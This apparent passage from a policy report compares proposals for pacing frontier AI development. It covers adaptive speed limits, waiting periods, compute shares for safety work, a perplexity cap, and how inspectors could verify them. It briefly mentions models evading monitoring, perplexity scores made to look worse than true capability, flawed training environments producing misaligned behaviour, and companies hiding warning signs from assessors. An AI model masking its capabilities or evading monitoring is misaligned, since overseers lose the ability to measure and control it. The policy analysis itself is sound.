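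Under the same equations, the group's example of a nine-month lag would add seven or eight months to the 18. Its example of minimum shares of 70 and 25 percent would add about ten months, if published safety research helps capability as much as the group assumes.

Slowing down early can be better than slowing down late while companies cannot protect their models from theft, because staying longer at lower levels of capability gives rivals less to steal. A cap in one country can also backfire if its rival does not slow down, as it did in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's separate paper on two countries.

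### The best limit in the worst case

Any regulator has to set limits without knowing everything a company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a company that can learn about a technology's dangers in two ways. It can scale the technology up and see what happens, which may do irreversible harm, or it can wait for more evidence, which delays any benefits. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

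They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best possible result in the worst case, whatever the company privately learns and however reckless it is. At each date, the regulator limits the technology to the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, and revises the limit as evidence arrives.

Suppose, with invented figures, that society gains 10 if the next step is safe and loses 20 if it is dangerous, while the company gains 10 or loses only 5. Society should go ahead if the chance of danger is below a third, but the company will go ahead if it is below two thirds. The regulator estimates the chance at 20 percent, so the limit allows the step. If the company has privately learned that the chance is 80 percent, it will hold back anyway, which benefits society. If it has learned that the chance is 50 percent, it will go ahead, but the regulator, without that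 information, would have done the same. Either way, society does at least as well as if the regulator had decided alone. No rule can guarantee more, because in the worst case the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't.

Among the rules with this guarantee, an adaptive limit is also the only one that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. The result still holds if people can use the wait to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it.

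This supports letting an agency change the pace instead of fixing a schedule in law. It doesn't show how strict the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. Their model has only one company and no foreign rival. The rule that does best in the worst case may not do best on average, so a government with good information might prefer another rule.

### Amodei's outline and the White House Accord

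Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains how these would work for companies at or near the frontier. A company would have to assess the risks when it started training a frontier model, when it started using one internally, and before release. Government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Under set thresholds, a company also could not train or deploy a more capable model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

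The speed limit is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's lag. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years in routine parts of their research, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, an AI would build its successor without anyone understanding how. Amodei would use the 60-to-90-day wait to separate these cases, and it would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

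A wait of two or three months is much weaker than a nine-month lag. The word "significantly" could also become a loophole, because a company might release a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is weaker still, and the company treats it as an experiment. Safety and security researchers can use the new model straight away. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said this helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This is an example of a company using a delay to improve its security, although fixed security flaws are much easier to measure than progress in making an AI's goals safe.

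Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, advocates embedded evaluators across the industry, like those Anthropic had promised, but he doesn't say it limits speed. The accord is voluntary, so it cannot make a company admit evaluators or act on what they find. Amodei's outline would add a compulsory wait and the power to block a model, but Congress would have to pass it. Parekh (2026) notes in the second part of *AI* that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

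### Limiting capability by perplexity

OpenAI wants developers to agree on how capable AI may become. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on superintelligence's abilities relative to people's. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

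Such limits need a measure of capability, and Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, its prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Under Pachocki's proposal, they would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

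A limit on perplexity has some advantages. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that models have mastered many of the tests used to compare them, but improvements in prediction have continued to accompany advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity also covers better algorithms. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks it would be much better than a limit on computing power alone, because more efficient use of chips seems to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

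Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using this one as a limit.

The most serious problem is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining results, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, yet it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

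Kaplan also argues that a company could, with almost no effort, make its model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly because it would never expect words like "zero" or "size", but it could still do dangerous research.

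Finally, the limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned AI. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this suggests, because Pachocki always meant perplexity to be one of several measurements. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The first measurement would have caught o3. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would be good but less effective than other pacing rules, and that it could be part of a wider set.

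### What inspectors would have to see

A rule that slows AI down at the right time is of little use if nobody can tell whether companies are following it.

| Rule | What inspectors must see | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Whether any computing power is training or improving models | Generate training data beforehand |
| Minimum shares | What the company uses its computing power for | Buy back data that an outside firm made with the company's own model |
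| Lag or waiting period | Which models do AI research | Describe capability research as exempt safety work |
| Perplexity limit | How well each new model predicts a shared set of texts | Worsen the score, or rely on reinforcement learning |
| Risk cap | The danger itself, as assessors judge it | Hide warning signs, or pressure the assessors |

Minimum shares are among the easiest rules to check, because computing power can be counted and auditors inside a company can see how it is used. The AI Futures Project would close the loophole in the table by banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce the shares if the penalties are sufficiently harsh.

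The lag is harder to check because inspectors have to decide what counts as AI research. The group thinks inspectors could learn to do this with practice. It would allow exceptions for safety work only if those exceptions did not make cheating too easy.

The risk cap is the hardest rule to apply. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain how to interpret the evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is a simpler question than the chance of a catastrophe. A cap would require numerical estimates of risk, and METR's published risk reports have given none. A hostile government could also use a vague judgement of risk to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share would be much harder to misuse this way because it is the same for everyone.

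Some of the information that inspectors need is starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Regulators could use the figures on computing power to check minimum shares, and those on AI research to see whether a waiting period was working. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

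The rules that are easiest to check therefore mostly don't slow AI down where it is most dangerous. A government could start with minimum shares or a lag, then add a risk cap once assessors had shown they could make useful estimates. The AI Futures Project favours aggressive pacing from roughly when AI fully automates coding. When it published its proposals in August, its members disagreed about whether to begin sooner, but all wanted to try moderate pacing immediately. They suggested reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing power for published safety research, so that auditors could find problems with the rule before much depended on it.
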